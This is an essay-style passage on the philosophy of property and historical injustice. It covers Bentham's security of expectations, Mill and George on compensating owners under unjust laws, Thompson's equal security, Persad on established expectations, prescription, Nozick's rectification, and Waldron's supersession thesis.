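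A tax can still be unjust even if all property rights are conventional. For example, it would be wrong to tax only members of Anna's religion. Followers of John Locke would reject Murphy and Nagel's premise, because they think that people have a natural right to what they produce by their labour. But their argument depends on how people acquired their property, so it does not protect holdings that came about in some other way. Bentham could not use this argument, because he held that property depends on law.

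### Unjust acts and unjust laws

Even if expectations cannot justify the law, they may still protect a holder whose title began with a wrong. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill accepts prescription, the rule that long, unchallenged possession becomes good title. He thinks that after a generation, removing people who probably hold the property in good faith would usually be worse than leaving the old wrong uncorrected.

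Mill adds that this reasoning does not apply to unjust laws, because a bad law is "a perpetual repetition of bad acts" for as long as it lasts. Someone who stole a field in 1790 committed one theft, and by 1850 other people may have built their lives on the land. But if a law of 1790 let landlords evict tenants unfairly, a tenant evicted under it in 1850 suffered a new wrong, however old the law was.

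The distinction is harder to apply to an estate that began in conquest and has since passed down under ordinary inheritance law. A critic can describe the wrong as the original seizure or as the continuing protection of its results. A useful test is whether changing the law for the future would end the wrong. Abolishing slavery stops people being held as slaves, but repealing an old statute of confiscation does not by itself return any land.

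Mill nevertheless thought the state owed owners compensation when it ended an unjust law. He wrote that property in human beings had no place in a just society, but that where the state had expressly legalised it for generations, abolishing it without full compensation would be "another wrong". He praised the British settlement of 1833 as a great measure of justice and did not mention paying the people it freed.

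He takes the same approach to land. He argues that private ownership of land is unjust wherever it does not serve the general good, because nobody made the land. The state may take it from the landlords, but must pay them its full value or an equivalent annual income.

Mill would not compensate people for losses from tariff changes, because everyone knows that tariffs vary from year to year. He also would not compensate holders of monopolies that the Tudor monarchs had granted and could withdraw at any time. In doubtful cases, he asks whether the state had recognised a privilege firmly enough to make it an institution or had only licensed it occasionally. His answer therefore depends on what the state gave people reason to expect, not merely on what they expected.

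### George against compensating landowners

Henry George, the American economist who wanted the public to take the rent of land through taxation, used Mill's point about unjust laws to argue against Mill's policy. In *Claim of Land Owners to Compensation*, a chapter of *Progress and Poverty* (1879), George calls private landownership "a fresh and continuous robbery". He thinks landlords commit the wrong again every day, because their rent comes from what people are producing now. He asks why people who were robbed yesterday should have to put up with being robbed tomorrow. He argues that if the land belongs to the people, they should not have to buy it.

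George also thought the purchase would leave landlords with the same advantage in another form, because the price of land includes expected increases in rent. Suppose a field brings in £300 a year but sells for £10,000, a return of 3 per cent, because buyers expect the rent to rise. If the state borrows the £10,000 at 5 per cent, it will pay £500 a year in interest and collect £300 in rent. Taxpayers will have to pay the other £200, and will gain nothing until the rent rises above £500. Mill had proposed a cheaper plan, under which landlords would keep the present value of their land and the state would take later increases they had not earned. George thought this might be better than nothing.

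He then appeals to the common law. If a court finds that land bought in good faith belongs to someone else, the buyer has no claim to compensation from the true owner. The buyer can also lose any house built on the land and have to account for past profits. George sees no reason for the public to treat landowners more generously, though he would let them keep their improvements and personal property.

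But the public, unlike an heir who turns up with an old deed, encouraged the buyer: its legislature defined the titles that landowners bought, and its courts enforced them. It is harder to justify taking something back without payment after encouraging people to buy it. George could answer that a child born today did not encourage anyone to buy land, and he does describe landownership as robbing infants of their birthright. That is a good reason not to leave the child permanently worse off, but it is less clearly a reason for the state to pay landowners nothing, since states regularly honour debts contracted before most of their citizens were born.

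Buyers may also have known that they were taking a risk. In a note on the website Wealth and Want, H. G. B. argues that people buy land with no guarantee that public policy will never change. A buyer who fears a new land tax will offer less, and the lower price partly compensates for the risk. If governments always compensated owners, buyers would stop worrying and pay more. Defending compensation because buyers had counted on it would then repeat the circular argument.

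### Promises and reliance

Defenders of expectations can agree that the law creates them and still hold that they have worth. Promises also depend on a convention. If people had no practice of promising, saying "I promise to pay you £100" would bind nobody. But given the practice, someone who makes that promise ought to pay, and the fact that the creditor expects the money only because of a convention would be a poor excuse for not paying.

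The comparison with promising shows that a conventional expectation can create a real duty, but a promise binds only the person who makes it. If a legislature encourages people to buy land, the state may owe them something when it changes the law, and it can meet that duty with compensation. A landless labourer has promised the landlord nothing. No one can promise away what belongs to another person, so Parliament could not give a planter a rightful claim to the people he enslaved. The comparison therefore supports Mill's policy of changing the law and compensating owners more than it supports Bentham's rule of preserving the distribution. It also supports only those expectations that the state actually created, and few governments promise that tax rates will never change.

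A simpler reply is that people's reliance is real whatever caused it. Waldron imagines a farmer in Taranaki, New Zealand, whose family has held a lease from the Crown for generations. It then emerges that there were grave irregularities in how the Crown acquired the land from its original inhabitants. The faulty title does not make the farmer's home and plans any less real. Even Cohen, who saw property as power over others, wrote that "only a very poor morality" would ignore the hardship of defeating expectations formed through long possession.

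The Stanford Encyclopedia entry argues that a family with no rightful claim to a flat cannot object to losing it merely because they are deeply attached to it. Even if that settles who should have the flat, the family will still suffer when they leave, and a government may have good reason to give them time or help to find another home.

Reliance can therefore count as a cost without justifying the law. Let b be the yearly gain from a better law, and c the one-off cost to people who relied on the old one. After t years the reform has produced a net gain of:

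bt − c

This is positive once t is greater than c/b. For example, if disappointing the present owners does as much harm as the new law does good in ten years, the reform is worthwhile provided the new law lasts longer than that. Giving notice can reduce c. Mill's point about repetition helps explain why the benefits can add up to a large total, since ending an unjust law prevents a new wrong every year. Bentham would reply that alarmed owners may invest less for years, which would reduce b and increase c. How long such alarm lasts is a factual question, so we cannot answer it with the argument about circularity.

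### Why taking from an unjust owner still seems dishonest

Many people condemn taking someone's property as theft even when they doubt that the owner should have it or think the distribution of wealth is unjust. Waldron calls this the normative resilience of property.

Other institutions are less resilient than property. People who reject a church's doctrine, for example, do not normally condemn others as heretics for rejecting it too. Property's resilience also has limits. Waldron suggests that taking someone's property may seem less dishonest if the system is extremely unjust or if the taker acts openly. It may also matter whether the taker is claiming an older right. The eighteenth-century English cottagers whom landowners accused of poaching and trespass often believed they were defending their own common rights.

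Waldron draws on several explanations. The Scottish philosopher David Hume observed that people become attached to what they have long possessed and may prefer it to more valuable things they know less well. The American legal scholar Margaret Radin argues that some possessions become part of who a person is. Her account gives more protection to a tenant's home than to the landlord's investment in it, so it would not defend every existing holding.

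Waldron himself suggests that breaking property rules can undermine trust. People have to live and work within the prevailing property system even if they oppose it, and he notes that Marx paid his rent in London. Someone who steals a hotel towel shows disregard for rules that other people rely on, and those people may wonder whether to trust the thief with their accounts.

A purely psychological explanation of these feelings would not show that they are justified. Marxists can say that the feelings come from ideology, which makes poor people ashamed to resist an unfair system. But Waldron thinks that the explanations can contribute to a justification. The pain of losing a home counts morally whatever its origin, and people who have to share one property system need to trust each other to follow its rules.

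The need for trust gives individuals a reason to respect current possession, but it gives legislators a weaker reason to preserve it. Someone who hides income from the tax authorities acts dishonestly, even if the tax code is unjust. But members of Parliament who openly repealed the code would deceive nobody, and taxpayers would still have rules to follow. The pain of loss counts against a reform as well as against a theft, but in the case of reform it is weighed against the benefits.

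Waldron concludes that resilience makes a property system harder to justify in the first place, because an unjust system will be hard to correct once people are attached to it. He applies this to the governments of Eastern Europe, which were then creating new systems of private property, and to the seizure of indigenous land in New Zealand, Australia and the United States. Present owners of that land would suffer real pain if they lost it, while descendants of the people who lost it may feel that they are somehow cheating by asking for it back. Waldron counts both effects among the harms of the original seizure.

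## Whose security is counted

The pain of losing a home or a farm gives the law a reason to protect people who have one. People with little property also make plans, but critics of Bentham argue that the law leaves most of those plans unprotected. William Thompson (1775–1833), an Irish landowner whom Bentham described as a disciple, used Bentham's own theory to make this argument. He stayed with Bentham in London for three months in 1822 and wrote much of his main book there and nearby.

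### Thompson's equal security

In *An Inquiry into the Principles of the Distribution of Wealth* (1824), Thompson accepts Bentham's greatest-happiness test and his assumption of diminishing marginal utility. He also assumes that people can get equal happiness from equal wealth, since nobody can measure the differences between them. He concludes that people should share equally anything that appears without labour. He imagines nature supplying enough hats each year for one or two per person. Giving one man twelve would gratify his vanity and leave others bareheaded in the cold.

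The case changes if people have to make the hats, because equal shares would take hats from their makers, who would then stop making them. Thompson therefore allows only as much inequality as production requires.

Thompson justifies some inequality by appeal to "security", by which he means people's exclusive possession of all the advantages of their own labour. Bentham's security covers whatever a person lawfully holds. A landlord who has collected rent for forty years therefore has a strong claim under Bentham's definition and a weak one under Thompson's.

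Thompson then argues that Bentham's point about alarm also applies to workers. If labourers keep losing what they produce, or seeing their neighbours lose it, they will work only enough to stay alive. Thompson thinks the effect is the same whether a robber or a law takes the goods. On this view, the insecurity that Bentham feared from levelling already existed among the poor, who paid tithes and taxes they had not agreed to and worked for wages set by people whose interests were opposed to theirs.

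Thompson also argues that small losses spread over many people can do more harm than a large loss to one person. A government that wants 1,000 shillings can take them all from one rich man or take one shilling from each of 1,000 poor people. If each poor person suffers a tenth as much as the rich man would, the second method causes 100 times as much suffering. The tenth is Thompson's assumption, but the second method does more harm as long as each poor person suffers more than a thousandth as much. He adds that governments like to spread losses because people tend to mistake an equally shared injustice for justice.

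Thompson concludes that his contemporaries were praising a "spurious unequal security", which protected the possessions of the rich however they had acquired them. Even defenders of the slave trade had appealed to it. He argues that if security applied to the slave as well as the owner, the law would have to guarantee the benefit of the slave's labour to both. Since it cannot do this, he would sacrifice the lesser interest to the greater and compensate the loser unless compensation would cause more harm than it prevented.

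Thompson sets out equal security in three rules:

- People should be free to choose what work they do and whether to continue it.
- Producers should keep everything that their labour produces.
- People should exchange those products only when both sides freely agree.

Many defenders of free markets would accept the first and third rules, which would abolish slavery, guild restrictions, monopolies and protective tariffs. The second rule made Thompson a founder of socialism.

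### Does labour create the whole product?

The second rule rests on a labour theory of property. Thompson argues that labour is the only source of wealth, so the people who do the work have the best claim to what it yields. He thinks materials, buildings and machines cannot add to their own value, and he compares crediting them with doing so to calling the spade the parent of the grain.

To show how much workers lose, Thompson describes a mechanic in the wool or cotton trade who earns about £30 a year. The mechanic pays £5 in rent, and his employer makes £10 in profit from his work. Thompson concludes that rent and profit take half of what the mechanic produces, but he uses £30 for both the mechanic's earnings and the value of his product. If the mechanic earns £30 and the employer makes £10, the product is worth £40, and rent and profit take 37.5 per cent of it.

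Thompson compares two measures of what workers should pay to use capital. Under the labourer's measure, owners receive enough to replace their buildings and equipment as they wear out, plus a modest payment for their trouble. Thompson calculates that the mechanic would then pay 65 to 75 shillings a year, instead of the 300 he pays in rent and profit. Under the capitalist's measure, owners receive all the extra output their equipment makes possible.

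Suppose a man can grow 10 sacks of grain by hand and 25 with a plough. The plough loses two sacks' worth of value each year, and its owner's trouble is worth one sack. Under the labourer's measure, the owner gets 3 sacks and the ploughman gets 22. Under the capitalist's measure, the owner gets 15 and the ploughman 10. Thompson thought the actual division usually fell between the two, depending on each side's bargaining power.

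Later economists have objected that the ploughman and the plough produce the 15 extra sacks together, so it makes little sense to credit all 15 to either one. Thompson could answer that labour made the plough too, but whoever paid for it gave up other things and may have waited years to get the money back. If owners are compensated only for wear and their trouble, they have little reason to lend ploughs to anyone. Thompson expected workers to save for their own tools instead, which is plausible for a plough but much less so for a steelworks.

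The theory is also hard to apply to joint work. If fifty people run a mill, there may be no way to work out what each of them produced, as Thompson later accepted in *Labour Rewarded*. A strict rule that producers keep everything they produce would also leave nothing for children or for people too old or ill to work.

The most serious difficulty comes from Thompson's utilitarianism. He argues that workers should keep their product because they will then produce more, not because they have a natural right to it. This argument supports paying workers whatever it takes to get them to work, which may be less than the whole product, and it equally supports paying savers whatever it takes to get them to save.

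Bentham also wanted the law to make labourers sure of the fruits of their labour. But according to Kaswan's 2008 paper, Bentham probably meant only that they should receive their pay, and he opposed a minimum wage. Kaswan suggests that a principle based on expectations suits investors better than producers.

The charge of unequal security does not depend on the labour theory. A weaver whose employer can dismiss her at a week's notice will find it hard to plan for next year, whoever created the value of the cloth. Bentham's reason for protecting the mill owner, that people need to be able to plan, is also a reason to give the weaver some protection.

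Thompson did not want workers to seize anything. He wrote that security was neutral between the labourer's measure and the capitalist's, because it forbade both sides to use force. If removing legal restrictions and spreading knowledge did not reduce the owners' share, he thought nothing else should be used to reduce it. He eventually proposed that people form cooperative communities of 500 to 2,000 members and own everything in common. Because members would agree in advance to share the product equally, nobody would have to choose between equality and security.

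These communities did badly. Kaswan recounts in *An Equality of Security* that New Harmony, which the reformer Robert Owen founded in Indiana, lasted less than three years, and that Ralahine in Ireland lasted from 1831 to 1833 and might have survived longer if its founder had not gambled. Thompson left most of his estate to start another community, but his sisters challenged the will, and the longest probate case in Irish history used up most of the money.

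### Oliver on expectations that conflict

Thompson saw that the owner's security could conflict with the slave's. In a 1940 article, the American economist H. M. Oliver argued that the problem was much more general. Persad (2015) revived the argument in *On H. M. Oliver's "Established Expectations and American Economic Policies"*, and says that nobody had cited it in the intervening 75 years.

Oliver was writing after the Great Depression, when several groups wanted the government to protect what they were used to having. Wealthy people wanted to keep their fortunes, farmers and homeowners their land and houses, and labour leaders wanted to maintain wages. These groups often opposed each other, but they all believed that economic policy should protect people's expectations. Persad finds equally broad support among recent philosophers, including liberals, utilitarians, communitarians and libertarians.

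Oliver thought this principle would defeat itself. When sales fall, a worker who expects a steady wage and an employer who expects a steady profit cannot both get what they expect. A bank expects its borrowers to repay, while a homeowner who has lost his job expects to stay in his house. If total income falls, someone's income has to fall, and the government can restore it only by reducing someone else's. Oliver concluded that preserving everyone's position could not work as a standard of economic justice, and he expected governments to abandon it.

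Persad compares this to what followers of Immanuel Kant call a contradiction in conception. A rule has this defect if it could not achieve its purpose once everyone followed it.

### How the policy survives

Persad explains why governments did not abandon the policy. Oliver had considered only people who already had expectations, but a government that wants to avoid disappointing pensioners, workers and homeowners can instead take from people who have not yet formed any.

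Suppose a country with an income of 100 spends 50 on pensions, 40 on wages and 10 on schooling. Its income then falls to 90. Pensioners and workers have planned around what they receive, but the youngest children have no plans that depend on the school budget.

| | Before the fall | Established expectations honoured | Everyone cut by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Wages | 40 | 40 | 36 |
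| Schooling | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 90 |

If the government honours established expectations, a 10 per cent fall in national income eliminates the whole school budget. The policy has still worked as intended, because no pensioner or worker loses anything.

The example also shows when Oliver is right. Let Y be total income and E the total that people have come to expect, here 90. The amount left for everyone else is:

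R = Y − E

As long as income (Y) is at least 90, the government can meet every established expectation by reducing R. If Y falls to 85, R would have to be −5, and pensioners and workers are in the conflict Oliver described. So the policy fails on Oliver's grounds only after nothing is left for newcomers.

It may also fail later. If the children grow up unable to read, they will produce less, and income may fall below 90 when they start work. Oliver predicted that protecting expectations would hamper the economy and reduce total income. Persad replies that lower income need not threaten people with established expectations. It may only make the most vulnerable people poorer, and the policy can then last a long time. He thinks the policy is feasible but unfair, and that its critics cannot count on it to collapse.

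The example is simpler than real budgets. Parents expect their children to go to school, teachers expect to keep their jobs, and both can vote. Children are therefore better protected than they appear in the table. Persad's argument is stronger for people who have nobody to plan for them.

His other examples include seniority rules, which protect people who already have jobs at the expense of the unemployed. Limits on building protect the value of existing homes and make it harder for others to buy. Governments have put low inflation ahead of high employment, partly to reassure people who hold wealth. Digital minds, if they come to exist, would also be newcomers.

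Oliver and Persad may both be right about American zoning law, which controls what people may build and where. Stahl (2013), in *Reliance in Land Use Law*, argues that courts have protected homeowners' reliance on existing zoning by letting suburbs keep rules that separate people by income and race. These rules harm people who might have moved there, as Persad would expect. But Stahl calls the effort to protect homeowners self-defeating, because house prices depend on forces that no suburb controls, as owners discovered when the property market crashed.

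Bentham counted material losses as well as disappointment, so his reckoning does not support removing the school budget. Children who lose their schooling suffer a material loss even though they feel no disappointment. If the first few years of school do more for a child than the last tenth of a pension does for a pensioner, the cut reduces total happiness. A government goes wrong when it aims only to prevent disappointment. Disappointed people complain, but a woman who never had the chance to buy a house may not know which planning rule kept her from buying one.

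### Workers' reliance on a steel plant

Workers also build up expectations over many years, and the law can ignore those too. Singer (2011), in *The Reliance Interest in Property Revisited*, describes a steel plant in Youngstown, Ohio, that the whole town depended on. Its owner, U.S. Steel, decided to close it around 1980. The workers' union offered to buy and run the plant, but the company refused to consider selling it to them.

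Singer calls the company's reasons inconsistent because it said both that the plant was unprofitable and that the union would hurt its business by competing with it. Both claims could be true. A plant that loses money for one owner might survive under another that accepted lower returns, and it would then take customers from the first owner's other plants. That would explain the refusal to sell, but it would not show that the town should bear the loss.

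The union asked a federal court to order a sale at fair market value. Judge Thomas Lambros sympathised and remarked that "a property right has arisen from this lengthy, long-established relationship" between the company and the community. But he found no precedent for such a right in Ohio law, and the appeals court agreed.

Singer argued in a 1988 article that Lambros could have recognised the right. He thinks people can acquire a legal interest in a property when its owner lets them into it for a long time and they come to depend on it. He suggested two remedies. A court could give the union or the town a right of first refusal, the first chance to buy the plant at the market price. Or the town could use eminent domain, the government's power to buy property compulsorily, and pass the plant to the union or another employer.

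This argument rests on the same premise as security of expectations, that reliance deserves protection. A U.S. Steel shareholder may have owned the stock for a month, while a steelworker may have bought a house, raised children and learned a trade in reliance on the plant. On that premise, the worker's claim is at least as strong as the shareholder's.

It is circular to answer that the law gave shareholders ownership of the company but gave workers no assurance that they could count on the plant, since the law could have given workers that assurance. Singer adds that owners have never had absolute rights. In *State v. Shack* (1971), for example, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that ownership of land does not include "dominion over the destiny of persons" whom the owner allows onto it.

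A better answer is that companies might hesitate to open new plants if every long-serving workforce had a claim on its plant, and people without jobs would suffer most. This would be another case of protecting people who have expectations at the expense of people who do not. The argument is strong against a duty to keep plants open, which is how the courts understood the union's demand. It is much weaker against a right of first refusal, because the company can still close the plant and will receive its market value if the workers buy it.

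The law has mostly gone the other way. Congress required companies to give notice before closing large plants, but Singer points out that notice does not change the balance of power between employers and workers. Washington State gave mobile-home owners who rented the ground under their homes the first chance to buy it if the landlord sold it. The state's supreme court struck the law down in 2000 as a taking of the landlord's property. Ohio later barred its towns from taking property for another private owner unless the property was "blighted", a word that probably would not cover a sound but empty factory. Singer admits that his original argument was "more utopian than realistic".

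Chartier (2003) observes in *An Approach to Rights in Plant Closing Cases* that plant closings became increasingly common in the United States from the early 1980s. The question therefore affected many towns besides Youngstown.

### Kelly's reply

P. J. Kelly's reading of Bentham offers the best defence against the charge of unequal security. Kelly (1990), in *Utilitarian Strategies in Bentham and John Stuart Mill*, finds a utilitarian theory of distributive justice in Bentham's writings on civil law. He disagrees with the legal philosopher Gerald Postema, who held that Bentham had no substantial concern with justice.

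Kelly reads Bentham as having two principles, where most critics see one. Under the security-providing principle, the legislator's goal must be to give everyone some protection of their person, possessions, legal condition and reputation, because everyone needs it to form a plan of life and carry it out. The disappointment-preventing principle requires the legislator to move from the existing distribution toward that goal without upsetting plans that people have already made. This limits the pace of reform but does not make the existing distribution the goal.

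This reading changes what the government should do with an income of 90. Children need schooling if they are ever to make plans of their own, so the government keeps the 10 in the school budget. That leaves 80 for pensions and wages. If both fall in proportion, pensioners receive about 44.4 and workers about 35.6. To reduce the disappointment, the government can announce the cuts early or borrow to phase them in over several years.

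On Kelly's reading, Bentham could also support helping the steelworkers without giving them the plant. If workers need a stable income to plan their lives, the state could provide unemployment pay and training, and the company could still close the plant after giving notice. Thompson would find this inadequate, because the workers would still depend on someone else's capital. But these measures would answer the complaint that only owners have any security.

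Some of Bentham's proposals fit this reading well. Kaswan lists several changes Bentham wanted in inheritance law, including an end to primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits the land, and equal rights for women to inherit and keep property. These reforms would have spread property more widely with each generation. Bentham also argued that security leads indirectly to equality, because when property is secure, large fortunes tend to break up and poor people can save.

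Other passages fit less well. In chapter 11 of the *Civil Code*, Bentham does not describe preserving the established distribution as temporary. According to Kaswan's earlier paper, he also believed the pain of destitution was an important motive for work, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to give everyone a secure basis for planning. Kaswan concludes that Bentham was hardly an egalitarian. Kelly can reply that chapter 11 is an attack on sudden levelling and that Bentham's detailed proposals are better evidence of his aims, but the text does not settle this. Defenders of security can adopt the two principles even if Bentham did not consistently hold them.

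They would still have to decide how fast to go, since slow reform has costs for people who are waiting for security. Suppose a reform of the building rules would be worth b a year to people who cannot afford a home, and the government phases it in evenly over n years. Compared with an immediate change, those people lose:

nb ÷ 2

If b is 4 and n is 20, the people waiting to own a home lose 40. The slower reform is better only if it spares existing homeowners more than 40 in disappointment and other harm. A legislator who counted only disappointment would leave that 40 out and always choose the slower reform, because people who never expected to own a home are not disappointed when they have to wait for one.

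## Stolen holdings and the passage of time

Victims of theft may lose their claim to the property while they wait, whereas people who want a reform can still ask for it later. Suppose that in 1900 an armed neighbour drives the Reed family off their farm. If they sued that year, almost everyone would want the judge to give the farm back. By 1930 the neighbour is dead, and his son has sold the farm at its market price to the Coles, who know nothing of the seizure. By 1960 the witnesses are dead too. The Coles have built a house and a dairy, a bank has lent them money against their registered title, and the Reeds' grandchildren live in a city. Nobody has remedied the seizure, yet the Coles have a much better case for staying than the neighbour ever had.

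Prescription is the last step in this process because it turns the Coles' long possession into a title that the Reeds can no longer challenge. Its defenders have to explain why time should make so much difference.

### Hume on possession and time

In *Of the rules, which determine property*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume begins with people who are just forming a society. They agree that possession must be stable but have not decided who should have what. Hume thinks they would naturally let everyone keep what they already hold, since people are attached to what they have long used. He rejects giving each thing to whoever would use it best, because people would never stop arguing over who that was.

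Hume limits this rule to the founding of a society. If the law went on giving property to whoever possessed it at the moment, he writes, it would exclude restitution, and every injustice "wou'd be authoriz'd and rewarded". The Reeds' neighbour therefore gets no help from Hume in 1900. In an established society, people acquire property in four other ways:

- **Occupation:** being the first to possess something.
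- **Prescription:** possessing something for a long time, when it has become unclear who had it first.
- **Accession:** owning something to which a lesser thing is closely connected, as the owner of a garden also owns its fruit.
- **Succession:** inheriting from a parent or near relation.

Accession and succession extend whatever title a person already has, including an unjust one. Hume's own examples of accession include the work of slaves.

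Hume explains prescription psychologically. Events in the distant past have little influence on the mind, so a title that is clear today will seem doubtful in fifty years, even if someone can prove the facts. As time passes, the first possessor's connection to the thing seems to weaken and the present possessor's seems to grow stronger. Hume argues that because time by itself produces nothing real, property must come from people's sentiments. He says much the same about political power. Long possession is the first source of authority he gives for established governments, since few royal families could trace their power back to a good title.

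This is plausible as an account of how people feel about old wrongs, but it gives the Reeds' grandchildren no reason to accept the result, especially if they do not share the feeling. Old facts also do not always become obscure. Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, describes how the British Crown bought most of New Zealand's South Island from the Ngai Tahu tribe in the mid-nineteenth century. The Crown paid just over £14,750 for 34 million acres, or about £1 for every 2,300 acres, and left the tribe 35,000 acres. In 1991 the Waitangi Tribunal, which New Zealand's government had set up to examine such grievances, found that the Crown had acted unconscionably. The records were good enough to establish this well over a century later.

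### Reasons for limiting old claims

Mill gives practical reasons for prescription. Witnesses die and documents disappear, so after enough time a court can't find out what happened. Honest owners may then be unable to disprove a false accusation about how their grandparents acquired a house. If such accusations could succeed at any time, no owner would be secure, even one with good title.

Mill also thinks prescription is often right in the individual case, apart from its effect on other owners. He compares old injustices to natural disasters. The longer the damage goes unrepaired, the more people build around it, and the more they would have to tear up to repair it. If a court evicted the Coles, they would lose their house, their dairy and their living, while the Reeds' grandchildren would gain a farm they have never worked.

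Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, argued in *The Elements of Politics* that the law should treat a possessor as the owner unless somebody proves otherwise, because evidence of ownership can fail in so many ways. He would also let long possession in good faith prevail over some older titles, for the sake of security.

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes was less satisfied with the usual reasons. He called the loss of evidence a secondary matter and asked why peace should be more desirable after twenty years than before. He preferred an explanation close to Hume's, that people come to feel that what they have long enjoyed is part of them and resent losing it however they got it. That explanation would also protect a thief who had kept stolen property long enough to become attached to it.

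In the *Civil Code*, Bentham allows prescription only where the possessor is honest, because confirming a dishonest possessor's title would reward crime, however old the criminal is. He treats heirs who know of the crime as accomplices and denies them protection too. He protects honest heirs because they would be as disappointed to lose the property as the original owner, and they also possess it. Bentham adds that a time limit does not make owners insecure if they know about it, because they can make their claim in time.

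That last point depends on whether the owner could have gone to court. A court can reasonably hold the delay against the Reeds if they knew they had thirty years to sue and did nothing, but not if they belonged to a people whom the courts refused to hear. Enslaved people and conquered peoples were often in that position, so neglect is a poor explanation for why they did not sue.

Mill's and Bentham's reasons for leaving the Coles on the farm don't rule out compensating the Reeds with money from somebody else.

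### Nozick's principle of rectification

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), the American libertarian Robert Nozick held that a holding's history determines whether it is just. On his theory, people are entitled to what they acquired justly when nobody owned it, or received justly from someone entitled to it. If everyone's holdings arose in these ways, distributive justice would give the state no reason to redistribute them, however unequal they were. But when someone has broken the rules of acquisition or transfer, a further principle applies, the rectification of injustice.

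Nozick defends a minimal state, which does little more than enforce contracts and protect people against force, theft and fraud. But his principle of rectification could require a great deal of redistribution. He considers a society whose history is mostly unknown. Victims of injustice usually end up worse off than they would have been, and the poorest group is the most likely to include victims of the worst injustices or their descendants. If the better-off are mostly the people who gained from those injustices, a rough remedy might be to make the poorest group as well off as possible.

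Nozick admits that this rule may be implausible, but he thinks every society should ask which workable rule comes closest to rectifying its own past injustices. He says that introducing socialism "as the punishment for our sins" would go too far, but that correcting severe enough injustices could require a larger state for a time. He also says that nobody can use his theory to condemn a society's welfare payments without first examining its history, unless it is clear that no past injustice could justify the payments.

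This concession matters because defenders of existing wealth often appeal to both history and expectations. They cannot consistently argue that owners deserve to keep what they acquired fairly, and then refuse to look at how those owners acquired it. Some libertarians reply that the duty to correct an old injustice is much weaker than the duty not to commit one, particularly when the present holder bought in good faith. That may be true of the Coles, but it is less persuasive for someone who received stolen land as a gift and has not yet relied on it.

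The rule of thumb is also poorly targeted. It would help a poor immigrant whose family suffered no injustice in the country, but give nothing to the prosperous grandchild of a family that had lost everything. Its advantage is that it can be applied without tracing anyone's ancestry. And because Nozick intends the correction to end, Bentham's objection that a leveller must keep interfering forever does not apply. Owners might still be alarmed if they doubted that the government would stop.

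### Do claims fade over generations?

Nozick left open how far back rectification should go. Philosophers who have tried to settle the question disagree partly because they differ on how permanent property rights are.

Suppose ten castaways divide a 100-acre island into ten equal farms. Ten more people then swim ashore, so an equal share is now 5 acres. David Lyons, who wrote about Native American land claims in 1977, thought such a change might justify abolishing the private farms if everyone would do better by pooling the land. A. John Simmons, a follower of Locke, thinks the original owners must usually give up part of their farms but keep a right to the rest. If a newcomer had stolen an original owner's whole farm, Simmons would let her reclaim 5 acres of it, whereas Lyons's argument might leave her with only a claim to a fair share of what the island produces.

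Lyons therefore strongly doubted that Native Americans have special claims to land on the ground that their distant ancestors lived on it first. They would have the same claim to a fair share as other citizens, though that claim could still be large if they have much less than others. On Simmons's view, they may be entitled to a fair share of the particular lands their ancestors lost.

Even if property rights last, nobody knows who would own the land now if the theft had not happened. Butt (2013), in *Inheriting rights to reparation*, quotes the philosopher Janna Thompson's point that the victims might have gambled their property away, invested it badly or given it to someone else. Each later generation would have made more choices that we can only guess at. Simmons replies that, given what historians know about Native American tribes, we can safely guess that they would not have sold the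 land they needed to survive.

George Sher argues that claims tend to shrink for a related reason. A wrongdoer is not responsible for everything that follows from a wrong, because some of it depends on what the victims do. If a thief takes the money a student had saved for medical school, she loses the chance of a doctor's salary. But she would also have had to study and work for it, so the thief does not owe her the whole salary for the rest of her life. The same applies to her children. If C is the original loss and each generation can trace only a fraction r of its parents' loss to the wrong, the claim after n generations is:

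C × rⁿ

If the loss was £100,000 and r was 0.7, the claim would fall to about £17,000 after five generations. Sher proposes no such rate. The value of r would be higher where poverty or discrimination left the children little choice. On his account, claims fade because of what people do in the meantime, not because time passes.

Descendants face another difficulty, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. In *Reparations and Symbolic Restitution*, Meyer gives the example of Robert, a modern descendant of people whom slave traders kidnapped in Africa. Without the slave trade, his ancestors would have lived in different places and had children with different people, and Robert would never have existed. So it is hard to see how slavery could have made him worse off than he would otherwise have been.

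Several philosophers, including Sher, Meyer and Bernard Boxill, have answered by locating the wrong at a later date. Boxill imagines two slaves, Beulah and Tom, who gain their freedom but receive no compensation. Once they have conceived a daughter, Eulah, the government could pay them what it owes without affecting whether she exists. It does not pay, so she grows up poorer than she otherwise would have. This gives Eulah a claim of her own, and if the government still has not paid when she conceives a child, that child may have one too.

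Sher concluded from this argument only that the child is probably owed something. Butt thinks it supports a larger claim, because earlier writers had imagined only a single failure to pay, soon after the original wrong. He describes a gambler who bets all his money on the number 13 every birthday and always loses. Someone who owes him compensation refuses to pay for ten years. If the debtor had paid at the start, the gambler would have lost the money, but he asked for it again yesterday, and the debtor wronged him again by refusing. Butt argues that descendants are in a similar position. Their parents might have spent an early payment, but the debtor could have paid at many later times.

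Butt is persuasive about debtors who still exist and still refuse to pay, because otherwise they could reduce their debts by not paying them. But repeated refusals do not obviously increase the debt. If the gambler was owed £10,000, he should receive £10,000 and perhaps something for the delay, but not £10,000 for every year he might have lost it. Butt's argument also changes how Mill's distinction between an old wrong and a bad law applies. A seizure in 1850 may be a single act, but a government that seized the land and has refused compensation ever since has continued to do wrong. This does not apply to the Coles, who never owed the Reeds compensation for anything they did.

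### Waldron's supersession thesis

The arguments about fading claims concern how much the victims' heirs can recover, on the assumption that the present situation is still unjust. Waldron's supersession thesis is more radical. In a 1992 passage quoted in Christie's *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, Waldron suggests that the lasting result of an unjust act may stop being unjust when circumstances change. The original act remains an injustice, but it may no longer be unjust for the people who now hold the land to be there.

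Waldron illustrates this with groups of people living on a large plain. Each has its own waterhole, and there is enough water for everyone. He describes three versions of what happens next:

- **Drought without theft.** The waterholes in the east dry up, except for one that group G acquired fairly. G could previously exclude its neighbours, group F, but now it has to share.
- **Theft, then drought.** F greedily forces its way into G's waterhole while its own is still full, which is unjust. Then F's waterhole dries up. F is now entitled to share G's water, as it would have been if it had never invaded.
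- **Theft that leaves people stranded.** F settles beside G's waterhole. If F had stayed where it was, its people could have walked to water in the west when the drought came. From G's waterhole the journey would kill many of their children, so G must share with them.

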